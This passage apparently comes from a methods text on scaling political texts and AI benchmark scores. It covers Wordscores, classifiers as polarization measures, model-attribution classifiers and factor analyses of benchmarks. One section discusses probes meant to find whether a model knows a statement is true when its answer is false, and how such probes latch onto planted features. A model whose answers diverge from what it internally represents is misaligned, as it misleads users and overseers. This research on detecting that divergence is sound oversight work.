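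Laver and colleagues therefore stretched the new texts' scores until they had the same standard deviation as the reference scores. But this makes a text's final score depend on which other texts are in the batch. If all of them are moderate, the stretching makes some look extreme. A later correction divides by the score of a reference text instead. In the example, the new speech scores 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, and adding other speeches wouldn't change that score.

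The analyst's main decision is which reference texts to use. Laver and colleagues' one firm rule is that the positions of these texts must be known with confidence. They also advise that the texts should cover the whole range of the dimension, contain as many different words as possible, and come from the same setting as the new texts. They found that manifestos and parliamentary speeches use very different vocabularies, so one shouldn't serve as the reference for the other.

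They also defend the approach against the charge that it assumes what it should discover. They argue that a purely inductive analysis of political positions is impossible, because someone eventually has to interpret the dimensions, and that requires assumptions about what they mean. With Wordscores the analyst makes these assumptions at the start, and with Wordfish at the end, when there is no objective way to choose between rival interpretations. This is a strong argument about naming the dimension. But an analyst who interprets the dimension afterward can still be surprised by it, as Proksch and Slapin were with the European Parliament, while one who fixes it beforehand can only find out where the texts lie on it.

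### The class affinity model

Perry and Benoit developed their class affinity model to measure how strongly each member supported or opposed the government in the 1991 Irish confidence debate. Every member voted with their party, so predicting the vote from a speech would have been pointless.

The model assumes that a speaker moves back and forth between a government mode and an opposition mode. In each mode the speaker chooses words at the same rates as that side's leaders. If θ is the proportion of the speech in government mode, then

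P(word) = θ × P(word | government) + (1 − θ) × P(word | opposition)

In the invented debate, "economy" makes up 60 per cent of the new speech, so 0.8θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.6 and θ = 0.6. A speech ten times as long with the same proportions would also give 0.6. Naive Bayes, which assumes that the whole speech belongs to one side, gives odds of about 6,200 to 1 that this rather balanced speech came from the government, and even higher odds for the longer one. A classifier's probability measures how certain it is which side a text belongs to, not how far the text leans to that side.

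In the affinity model, the government leads the opposition by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is also the corrected Wordscores result. Perry and Benoit proved that corrected Wordscores is the first step of the procedure that fits the affinity model, if that procedure starts from an even split. The two methods therefore agree closely for moderate texts but can differ for extreme ones.

For the real debate, they again used the three leaders' speeches from their naive Bayes test as references, and the other 55 speeches fell in a plausible order. Government backbenchers were generally more lukewarm than ministers, and the centrist opposition party, Fine Gael, was more moderate than the parties to its left. One former prime minister in Fine Gael scored as unusually favourable to the government. His speech attacked its economic record more than its conduct in the corruption scandals that had led to the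 vote, so his vocabulary was closer to the ministers'. His score seems to reflect his choice of topic, at least in part.

Perry and Benoit object that Wordfish offers "no guarantee" that the recovered trait is the one the analyst wants. They ran it on the same speeches, and its positions correlated with theirs at 0.82. But the leaders of the two sides were not the most extreme speakers in the Wordfish results, so they concluded that the main difference in the debate was something other than government against opposition.

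The objection is right in principle, but this is weak evidence for it. The affinity model places the leaders at the ends of its scale by design. A backbencher might well attack the government more fiercely than the leader of the opposition does, and a Wordfish scale that placed the backbencher further out would then be correct. The comparison also has no outside measure of the speeches, so the correlation of 0.82 shows how far the methods disagree but not which of them is wrong.

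### Accuracy as a measure of polarization

Classification can also measure how far apart two groups are, rather than where each text lies. Peterson and Spirling (2018), in *Classification Accuracy as a Substantive Quantity of Interest*, trained classifiers to tell whether a speech in the British House of Commons came from a Labour or a Conservative member. They count a period as polarized when the classifier makes few mistakes, since frequent mistakes mean that the parties sound alike.

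They used 3,573,778 speeches from 78 parliamentary sessions between 1935 and 2013, with a vocabulary of 24,726 words. For each session, they trained four simple classifiers, including logistic regression, and tested them on held-out speeches. They estimated the probability that a member was a Conservative by averaging the predictions for all of that member's speeches. They measured each session's accuracy as the share of members that the best classifier assigned to the right party.

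Accuracy fell during the 1930s and was lowest during the Second World War. It rose after Labour's victory in 1945, changed little until 1979, and jumped when Margaret Thatcher became prime minister. It peaked around 1987, then declined, more quickly after Tony Blair became Labour leader in 1994. By the end of the period, it was back to its mid-1960s level. A statistical test found abrupt changes in 1948, 1978 and 2001. Most historians of British politics would recognise this outline.

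When Peterson and Spirling used a more powerful classifier, average accuracy increased from 0.74 to 0.80 but rose and fell in the same pattern, so the trend doesn't seem to depend on the algorithm. They also simulated parliaments in which members mixed partisan words with neutral ones. The parties looked falsely similar when neutral words made up more than about 60 per cent of the speeches, but estimates for individual members also became less precise. In the real data, the estimates were not noticeably less precise during the post-war consensus, which suggests that the low accuracy of those years wasn't just noise.

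The quantitative check against manifestos provides weaker support. The gap between the two parties on the Manifesto Project's left-right index changes over time in a broadly similar way, but its correlation with accuracy was only about 0.16. Peterson and Spirling call this reasonable because manifestos and speeches serve different purposes. Most of the case therefore still rests on agreement with the historical record, which is as weak a test here as it was for the German manifestos.

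The wartime low in accuracy is also hard to interpret. In most sessions one party was in government and the other in opposition, so the party labels also separated ministers who answered questions from critics who asked them. During the war both parties had ministers in Churchill's coalition, which would have lowered accuracy even if the parties' views had stayed just as far apart as before.

### Goet's two centuries of Commons speeches

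Goet (2019), in *Measuring Polarization with Text Analysis*, compared supervised and unsupervised measures over a much longer period, using 6.2 million records of Commons speeches from 1811 to 2015. He proposed a common framework for validating both types of method.

He concluded that polarization in speeches should be measured with supervised methods that use party affiliation, because unsupervised methods can pick up differences in topic instead of stance, as in the earlier example. Parliamentary speeches are especially prone to this problem because members talk about whatever is on the agenda, and a day's business may include a railway bill, a colonial war and a question about drains.

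A collection that covers two hundred years makes this problem worse. The vocabulary of 1811 differs from that of 2015 in ways unrelated to party, so a single scale fitted to the whole period could easily order the texts by date. The same problem appeared in German manifestos spanning only 36 years. Fitting each session separately avoids it, but then a wide spread in one session may not mean the same thing as a wide spread in the next.

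Party labels solve part of this problem because they direct the method to the same contrast every time. They also suit Goet's question particularly well, because polarization in this literature means the distance between parties, so a measure trained on party labels compares the right groups by definition. The result is good evidence that Wordfish measures party polarization poorly in long runs of speeches, but it is much weaker evidence about cases where the researcher doesn't know which groups to compare.

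### What else the labels separate

A classifier uses anything that helps it tell the two groups apart. Suppose that within each party, topic scores have a variance of 9 and stance scores a variance of 1, and that the two are uncorrelated. The parties' averages differ by 1 on stance and by 6 on topic, perhaps because one party has been holding a series of debates on farming. The best linear classifier divides each difference by the variance, which gives

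score = (6/9) × T + (1/1) × S = 0.67T + S

If both scores are normally distributed, this classifier is right about 87 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent using stance alone. A researcher who treated accuracy as a measure of polarization would mistake the extra 18 points for ideological distance, when they come entirely from the farming debates. Individual members' scores are no better as a measure of ideology, because topic accounts for 80 per cent of the variance within each party.

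Supervision thus removes irrelevant variation only if that variation is unrelated to the labels. Topic was harmless in the example at the start of this section because the labels recorded stance itself. When the labels are a proxy for stance, as party membership is, the classifier also picks up everything else correlated with party. Peterson and Spirling acknowledge that their measure makes most sense when the parties discuss the same subjects in different words, and they recommend checking this by inspecting the words that separate the parties.

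Perry and Benoit calculated how much each speech's position would change if a given word were deleted. In their first version, the most influential word on the opposition side was *the*, which affected all 55 speeches. On the government side it was *and*. The leaders happened to use these words at slightly different rates, and because the words are common, the small differences added up. Rare words such as *proof* also had a large influence, although they occurred only once in the reference speeches. Removing both groups cut the vocabulary from 9,731 words to 1,321.

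Laver and colleagues deliberately kept words like *the* because they wanted a method that works in languages the analyst can't read. They assumed that if reference texts use a common word at different rates, the difference is informative. With three reference speeches, though, the difference may reflect only how those three speakers talk.

The other limitation, which is harder to repair, is that a classifier measures only the contrast it was trained on. A classifier trained on government and opposition places every speech on a single scale between the two. If the members also disagree about Europe, and that disagreement divides both sides, the scores will not reflect it or indicate that anything is missing. High accuracy may even make the analyst less inclined to look. A classifier trained to separate left from right would have missed the attitudes to European integration that Wordfish found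 in the European Parliament.

### Which language model wrote this?

A classifier trained on AI outputs can be highly accurate even when it is unclear what that accuracy means. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and trained a classifier to identify which one had written each answer. After training on 10,000 answers per model, it correctly identified the source of 97.1 per cent of new answers, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing.

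The number alone shows only that the models differ. To find out how, Sun and colleagues removed different kinds of information from the answers and retrained the classifier on what was left.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with all text masked | 73.1% |
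| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Answers summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Word choice alone is nearly enough to identify the model, and formatting alone helps a lot. Translation into Chinese removes all the original English words, yet accuracy stays above 90 per cent. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models also differ in the content of their answers. This is probably right, but translation also preserves an answer's length, the order of its points and its level of detail, so "content" has to include these too.

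These results can't be added up to find how much of the difference each clue accounts for, because the clues overlap. A model that often gives numbered steps will have distinctive formatting, words and order of points. The original classifier could have reached 97 per cent by relying mostly on any of several clues, so we can't tell from its accuracy which it used.

A simpler classifier, logistic regression on single words and word pairs, is easier to interpret. It reached 85.5 per cent accuracy, and its largest weights were on words and phrases like "certainly" and "such as" for ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. These habits are real but rather trivial. If one of the models had also been more likely to give dangerous medical advice, detecting a few such answers among thousands would have added almost nothing to the classifier's accuracy, so training would not have favoured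 using them.

Accuracy also stops being informative once it gets close to 100 per cent. Classifiers could tell every pair of the five chatbots apart at least 97 per cent of the time, so accuracy hardly shows which pairs are more alike. It is more informative for similar models. Classifiers distinguished four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model with 59.8 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 25. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the accuracy of telling them apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 per cent, where guessing gives 50. This drop is meaningful because the experimenters knew what had changed.

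In another test, Sun and colleagues trained the classifier on five of six models and then gave it the sixth model's answers. With Grok left out, the classifier labelled 82.8 per cent of Grok's answers as ChatGPT's. Sun and colleagues reasonably use this as a measure of similarity. It also shows that a classifier assigns anything outside its contrast to the nearest available label, so the result didn't show whatever made Grok different from all the others.

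### Looking for truth without labels

Researchers have had the same dispute about language models' internal activations. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues wanted to determine from a model's activations whether a statement is true, even when the model's answer is false. Human labels are a problem here because people can label only questions they can answer, and a classifier trained on those labels might learn what people would say instead of what is true.

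Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), replaces labels with a logical requirement. It has four steps.

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and record the model's activations for both.
2. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This is meant to remove the difference between the two endings themselves.
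3. Use a probe, which is a small classifier that reads activations, to convert each text's activations into a probability that the text is true. Call the two probabilities p⁺ and p⁻.
4. Adjust the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all questions.

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to 1, since exactly one of the answers is true. The second penalizes it for assigning 0.5 to both answers, which would make the first term zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, two values of 0.5 give 0.25, and 1 and 0 give zero.

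Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten collections of questions. Averaged over five models, it was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers, corrected for bias toward one option, and 83.7 per cent for a supervised probe trained on the correct answers. CCS did best in the test closest to its purpose, in which the prompt began with a series of wrong answers. These prompts reduced the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while that of CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8.

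The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", because swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged. Wordfish has the same sign problem. Burns and colleagues chose the direction with the higher accuracy, which uses a small amount of information from the labels. They also described a way to avoid using the labels in principle.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss leaves far more than the sign undetermined. For example, a probe could assign p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to every question with an even number of letters, and the reverse to the rest. Its probabilities add up to 1 and are completely confident, so the loss is zero. The same construction works for any property that divides questions into two groups, so logical consistency can't distinguish truth from other such properties. The proof shows only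 that such probes exist. A simple probe may be unable to compute many of these properties from real activations, and which one it learns depends on what is prominent in those activations.

Farquhar and colleagues then tested the methods on prompts with planted properties. They used the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and film reviews that were either positive or negative. With ordinary prompts, CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods, PCA and a clustering method, identified the sentiment well. They then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50 per cent, the level of guessing. PCA and clustering now separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts, and so did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values.

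A small calculation shows how an irrelevant word can have this effect. Suppose that, in some direction, the activations for the "positive" and "negative" endings differ by 5 on average when the prompt contains "Banana" and by 3 when it contains "Shed". Step 2 subtracts the overall average difference of 4. This leaves +1 for Banana and −1 for Shed, which divides the prompts cleanly into two groups. True and false answers would produce the same pattern, so the methods pick up whichever division is larger.

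A more realistic test included, for each review, a sentence giving the randomly chosen opinion of a character called Alice. The methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. In another test, the prompt described Alice's general attitude to companies without stating her answer, and almost half of the CCS probes learned her opinion on questions about companies.

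With the planted features added, plots of the activations still showed positive and negative reviews as smaller groups within the Banana and Shed groups. A supervised probe should be able to use this difference in sentiment. Randomly assigning the words makes its task easier, because a word unrelated to the labels doesn't help predict them. If Alice had usually been right, however, her opinion would also have predicted the labels, and the supervised probe might have learned it instead, which is the same problem as in the farming debate.

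Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS makes much the same predictions as PCA on the differences between paired texts. The logical requirement seems to add little, and the predictions depend mostly on the pairs. The researcher chooses the contrast by writing "positive" and "negative" at the end of each review, so CCS is unsupervised only in that nobody labels which answers are correct.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) offers a partial remedy. It groups the paired activations into clusters and subtracts the averages within each cluster. In the example above, this would subtract 5 from the Banana pairs and 3 from the Shed pairs, which would remove the planted difference. The method works for distractions that form their own clusters, but if the clusters matched the true answers, it could remove the truth signal. It also doesn't help distinguish what is true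 from what some character in the text would say. Farquhar and colleagues expected more sophisticated methods to have this last problem too, because a consistent character's opinions obey the laws of logic just as facts do.

On this evidence, supervised probes are the better choice for questions with known answers. They did better by about 12 percentage points in Burns and colleagues' tests. The original reason for avoiding labels still applies to questions nobody can answer. A supervised probe can be used on those, but only by assuming that what it learned from the easier questions carries over.

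### Asking a language model to place the text

In a third approach, the researcher names a scale, such as economic left to right, and asks a language model where each text lies on it. This requires no labelled texts or table of counts. Le Mens and Gallego (2025), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, did this with single sentences or tweets and averaged the answers for each document or politician. If the model places a short manifesto's three sentences on the economy at 8, 7 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, the manifesto's position is 6.

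They tested models including GPT-4 and Llama 3 on tweets by US senators, British party manifestos and European Union policy speeches in ten languages. They compared the models' estimates with expert coding, coding by paid online workers and recorded votes. The best models' estimates had correlations above 0.90 with these benchmarks and were generally more accurate than those of supervised classifiers trained on large amounts of research data. For comparison, scaling the hand-coded categories of Western manifestos had given a correlation of 0.81 with expert surveys.

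This works better than counting words because a language model can distinguish the two opposed sentences about migrants and crime, and can filter out a sentence about drains. Because it uses the meaning of each sentence, it also works on short texts, which were Wordfish's main weakness.

The accuracy figures need some caution because correlations across all senators may again mostly reflect the gap between the parties. Language models' training data also includes a lot of text about well-known politicians and manifestos. A model that recognises a passage might, like a human reader, rely on the party's reputation, which would raise its agreement with experts who know the same reputations. Le Mens and Gallego warn that the method needs validation in each new application. A fair test would use texts written after the model's training, with names removed.

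This approach requires no labelled texts, but in one respect it is more heavily supervised than Wordscores, because the researcher describes the dimension in words and the model interprets them using meanings it learned from human writing. This makes it easy to try many scales on the same texts. A researcher with a list of fifty traits could score every answer from a chatbot on all of them in an afternoon, but would still miss any trait that isn't on the list.

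## Factors in AI benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand science questions with an answer key. Developers usually publish a new model's scores on a dozen or more benchmarks. Scores from many models form a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, so the models are the respondents and the benchmarks are the items. Each cell contains the share of tasks the model got right, rather than a yes or a no.

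A table of AI benchmark scores, unlike one of exam results, is mostly empty. Few people run old models on new benchmarks, and developers lose interest in a benchmark once every model scores close to 100 per cent, so two models released years apart may have no benchmark in common.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI designed its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare such models. The index combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale of "general capability". *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method, which is essentially two-parameter IRT with a benchmark score in place of the probability of a yes:

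score = logistic(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's discrimination. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) gives an example with α = 1. A model that scores 88 per cent is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27 per cent is 1 unit below it, so their capabilities differ by 3 units.

Scores from models that were tested on several benchmarks put those benchmarks on a common scale of difficulty. Suppose that model P scores 73 per cent on an easy benchmark and 12 per cent on a hard one, both with α = 1. P's ability is 1 unit above the difficulty of the easy benchmark and 2 units below that of the hard one, so the two difficulties are 3 units apart. Model Q was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 50 per cent. Q's ability is therefore 2 units above P's, and its expected score on the easy benchmark is 95 per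 cent. In practice, Epoch also has to estimate α for each benchmark, so it needs several shared models. It fits all the available scores together and leaves out the empty cells.

As with other scaling models, the zero point and the unit are conventions. Lewis notes that Epoch once scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and now scores it at 150, because Epoch changed how it sets the scale.

### One large factor

The ECI, like Wordfish, assumes a single dimension, so the index alone is not evidence that one is enough. Correlations between benchmarks provide some evidence. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models they share and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Rankings on one benchmark therefore predict rankings in other categories almost as well as in its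 own. Some pairs may have had as few as five models in common, so the individual correlations are much less reliable than the median.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75 per cent of the total variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. A factor's share of the variance is the average of its squared loadings, so a typical loading here is about 0.87. Two benchmarks with that loading should correlate at about 0.75, close to Epoch's median.

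The share of variance explained by the first component varies between studies. For Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham ran a PCA on the scores behind the ECI and found that the first component explained about half of the variance. Its main weights were all positive, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first component explained 90 per cent of the variance for 19 models on five benchmarks. Krakauer notes that the figure is typically 40 to 60 per cent in tests of human intelligence. The difference between the two AI results is probably due in large part to the choice of benchmarks. Burnham's set included video questions and computer-operation tasks, while Krakauer's five were all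 text tests of knowledge, mathematics, science or coding.

### The release-date confound

Part of this factor comes from comparing models released years apart. Suppose that mathematics and coding skill are unrelated among models of the same year, and that each has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the average of both rises by 2 from one year to the next. If an analyst pools equal numbers of models from three successive years, the yearly averages have a variance of 8/3 and the two skills correlate at

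(8/3)/(8/3 + 1) = 0.73

Progress over time alone can therefore produce a correlation as large as Epoch's median. Epoch acknowledges the problem. One of its measures covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so their rankings can differ more from one benchmark to another.

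Release date makes the factor look larger but does not account for all of it. To measure its effect, an analyst can regress each benchmark on release date and factor-analyse what remains. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) did this for 96 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Release date accounted for half of the variation in the first factor. In a three-factor solution, removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. In Krakauer's smaller table, the first component fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and it still passed parallel analysis.

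The adjustment also removes real progress, since later models are mostly better, but it leaves differences in size between models released at the same time. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is often little more than a proxy for a model's parameter count. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what its users claim it measures. By this standard, a factor that mostly reflects parameter count reveals little, since the developer already knows that number. Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, uses size to predict several capabilities, then uses those capabilities to predict scores, allowing for measurement error. On results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, it removed the dominant factor and predicted held-out benchmarks better than the scaling-law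 method he compared it with.

### Why studies find different numbers of factors

Other studies report several factors. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight.

| Study | Models | Tests | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 |
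| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 |

The studies that found several factors used more tests, with barely more than one model per test. Their larger counts may be more accurate, because a wider range of tests can reveal additional abilities. But with so few models per test, many correlations arise by chance, so some of the extra factors may be spurious.

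The number of factors also depends on the rule used to choose it. Maimon and colleagues used the Kaiser criterion, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, and required the factors to cover 85 per cent of the variance. The Kaiser criterion is especially lenient here, since the largest eigenvalue in random data with 60 rows and 44 columns is typically about 3.2. Two language models then named the factors from summaries of the tasks with the highest loadings. Some groupings are unexpected, such as a mathematics test that shares a "precision and fidelity" factor with a summarisation task. Maimon and colleagues report that the structure was stable when they changed the tasks and models, but they don't claim that eight is the only correct number of factors.

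The choice of models affects which factors appear, because factor analysis can detect only abilities that vary within the table. The ADeLe Team, who developed scales for rating the demands of test questions, point out that an ability shared by every model of a generation will not appear as a factor, and neither will one that they all lack. If all 60 models can write grammatical English, no factor for grammar will appear, however important grammar is to their performance. The team instead define 18 capabilities in advance and rate how much of each a question requires. This avoids dependence on a particular population of models, but it can't reveal capabilities outside those 18.

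Krakauer compared generations of models on four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64 per cent among four models released from September 2024 onward. He suggests that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, introduced a second dimension. Four models are far too few to tell, because the first component would typically account for around 60 per cent of the variance by chance even if the four benchmarks were unrelated.

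In Zhu's study, parallel analysis kept only one factor because the others didn't stand out from noise in a table of 96 rows. His prediction tests suggest that the smaller factors still contained some information. He predicted each benchmark from the other 11, refitting the factors each time without the scores to be predicted. For four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work, using three factors instead of one reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95 per cent interval 0.019 to 0.055), on scores with a variance of 1. The gain is small, and it reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees instead of linear ones.

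### The "Claudiness" component

Burnham's PCA produced a second component he had not been looking for. He included only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. If a model had several reasoning settings, he used its best score on each benchmark. He converted the scores to log odds. Because PCA needs a complete table, he then filled each gap with an average from the five most similar models, weighted by similarity.

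Seven benchmarks accounted for over 80 per cent of the second component's total weight.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operates a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operates a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Builds factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Answers questions about videos | −0.35 |
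| VPCT | Predicts simple physics from images | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solves research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

Burnham first described the component as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision… and also bad at math?" Agentic tasks are those in which a model takes many steps by itself. He showed the component to a colleague, who said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Burnham renamed the component "Claudiness".

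The first name came from the table's columns (the benchmarks) and the second from its rows (the models). The two names imply different explanations. If agentic skill really trades off against vision and mathematics, the component should remain when the Claude models are removed, but it should weaken greatly if it reflects one developer's priorities. The second name also depends on the component's arbitrary sign, since flipping it would put OpenAI's models at the top.

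This is an honest and interesting report of an unanticipated dimension, but the evidence is weak. People had chosen every benchmark, so the analysis could reveal only how the scores vary together. Burnham evidently did not expect this pattern, although he thought afterward that it matched the public impression of Anthropic's priorities. Parallel analysis put the component on the border of significance. Filling in missing scores may have strengthened it, because a Claude model's nearest neighbours may well be other Claude models, and using their scores would make the Claude models look more alike. The component was also not tested on new data. An analyst could test it on later Claude models by fixing the weights beforehand and checking whether the new models again score high.

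The one-factor studies do not contradict the finding. Krakauer's second component, which explained 7 per cent of the variance, separated school arithmetic and short coding problems from harder mathematics and science. His five benchmarks included no video or computer-operation tasks, so his analysis could not have reproduced Claudiness.

### One ability, or everything improved at once

Burnham offers two explanations for the main factor, and both would produce nearly the same table of scores. In what he calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

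Psychologists have argued over the same ambiguity for more than a century. Spearman thought his general factor was a kind of mental energy. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can also arise when each test draws on a random sample of many small, independent abilities. If each test uses three quarters of the abilities, any two tests share enough of them to correlate at about 0.75, even though no single ability underlies all the tests.

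AI history has examples of both worlds. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go but could do nothing else, while early language models improved at many tasks through training on ordinary web text. Burnham considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, which would be less necessary if one ability carried over to everything. But he adds that developers may be spending this money even though training on one task also helps with others.

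Burnham suggests that a better test would be a benchmark of something unusual that developers haven't trained for. If scores on it correlate strongly with scores on other benchmarks, that would support the deep explanation. Haznitrama and colleagues provide an example in a study designed for another purpose, in which they gave ten models versions of three tests that neuropsychologists use on people. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but the score on visual pattern puzzles correlated at only 0.09. The puzzles look like a test of an ability outside the main factor. However, the sample is tiny, and the models were generally weaker with images, so the puzzles may partly have measured how well the models could see the patterns. It is also hard to know which tasks are unusual for a model, because developers rarely disclose their training data.

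### Individual questions and several abilities

A benchmark score does not show which questions a model got right. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed the answers of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard to individual questions from six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures by how well each fitted the correlations and predicted held-out answers. They measured prediction by AUC, the probability of ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one, where guessing gives 0.5.

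A model with a single general factor had an AUC of 0.90. Adding a separate factor for each benchmark, uncorrelated with the general one, raised the AUC to 0.95 and slightly improved the fit to the correlations. When Hardy and colleagues let the benchmark factors correlate with one another, the fit improved again but the AUC fell to 0.77, a typical sign of overfitting. The best description was thus a general factor plus something specific to each benchmark, which may be a skill or just a question format. Some questions remained correlated after the model had accounted for all its factors, which violates the independence assumption of IRT.

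Many of the 4,000 models are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, so they are far from independent, and the most popular model families heavily influence the factors.

Multidimensional IRT estimates several abilities for each model, and as in factor analysis, these can be rotated without changing the fit. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) used varimax rotation on 858 questions and obtained three factors, named quantitative reasoning, procedural commonsense and resistance to misconceptions. The leading questions for each factor came largely from one benchmark, which is consistent with Hardy and colleagues' results. The model rankings were very uncertain. For the top five models on each factor, every rank interval included first place, and many spanned dozens or hundreds of places.

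*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) fixes the rotation with anchor benchmarks, each assumed to measure only one ability. A mathematics test might define the first ability and an instruction-following test the second. It treats a model's ability as the sum of a part shared by its family and a part predicted from its size and training data. Anchors make the axes interpretable, but the researcher has to specify them beforehand, as in confirmatory factor analysis.

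Language models, unlike pupils, can also provide a probability for each answer option. Two models may both choose the right option, one giving it a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.40. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) fits such probabilities together with right-or-wrong answers in one IRT model. This helps because there are few distinct models compared with the number of questions. In the paper's simulations, adding models with probabilities improved the estimates of question difficulty and discrimination more than adding models with only right-or-wrong answers. But some developers don't release probabilities, and a reasoning model's final answer depends on a long intermediate text, so its probability is not directly available. When Takayama and Shimizu combined two leaderboards that used the same questions, estimated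 abilities shifted systematically with the testing procedure.

### Whether capability has a unit

Lewis objects that capability scales can rank models but can't measure the distances between them. For example, the 3-unit gap between scores of 27 and 88 per cent comes from the logistic curve, which Epoch uses by convention, and other S-shaped curves can fit the scores just as well. If each benchmark can have a differently shaped curve, any stretching of the scale that keeps the models in order fits equally well.

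This makes claims about the speed of progress hard to interpret. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that estimated capability rose linearly over time, although the model was given no dates, and proposes using the scale to detect sudden accelerations. Progress on the ECI later appeared to have sped up in 2024. Lewis suggests that the benchmarks may explain this. In his account, those released from 2024 onward have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones and mainly test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit the reasoning models that appeared at about the same time. He calls the evidence far from conclusive.

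The objection matters little for ranking models, because ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order. But judging whether one year's progress was twice the next year's requires a well-defined unit. Lewis argues that even a scale with such a unit would measure the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, and that those odds could be related to skill at mathematics or programming by almost any increasing function.

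## Factors in what models say about themselves and in what they do

Two models with the same benchmark scores can differ in how cautious, wordy or willing to disagree they are. Researchers have looked for the dimensions behind such differences in models' answers to questionnaires about themselves and in records of what models do. Each row of the table is again a model, but each column now shows how much the model agrees with a statement or how often it takes an action, instead of a test score.

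### A questionnaire written for language models

Most early studies gave models personality tests designed for people, usually tests of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). When the answers failed to predict a model's behaviour, it was unclear whether models' descriptions of themselves were uninformative or human traits were the wrong ones to ask about.

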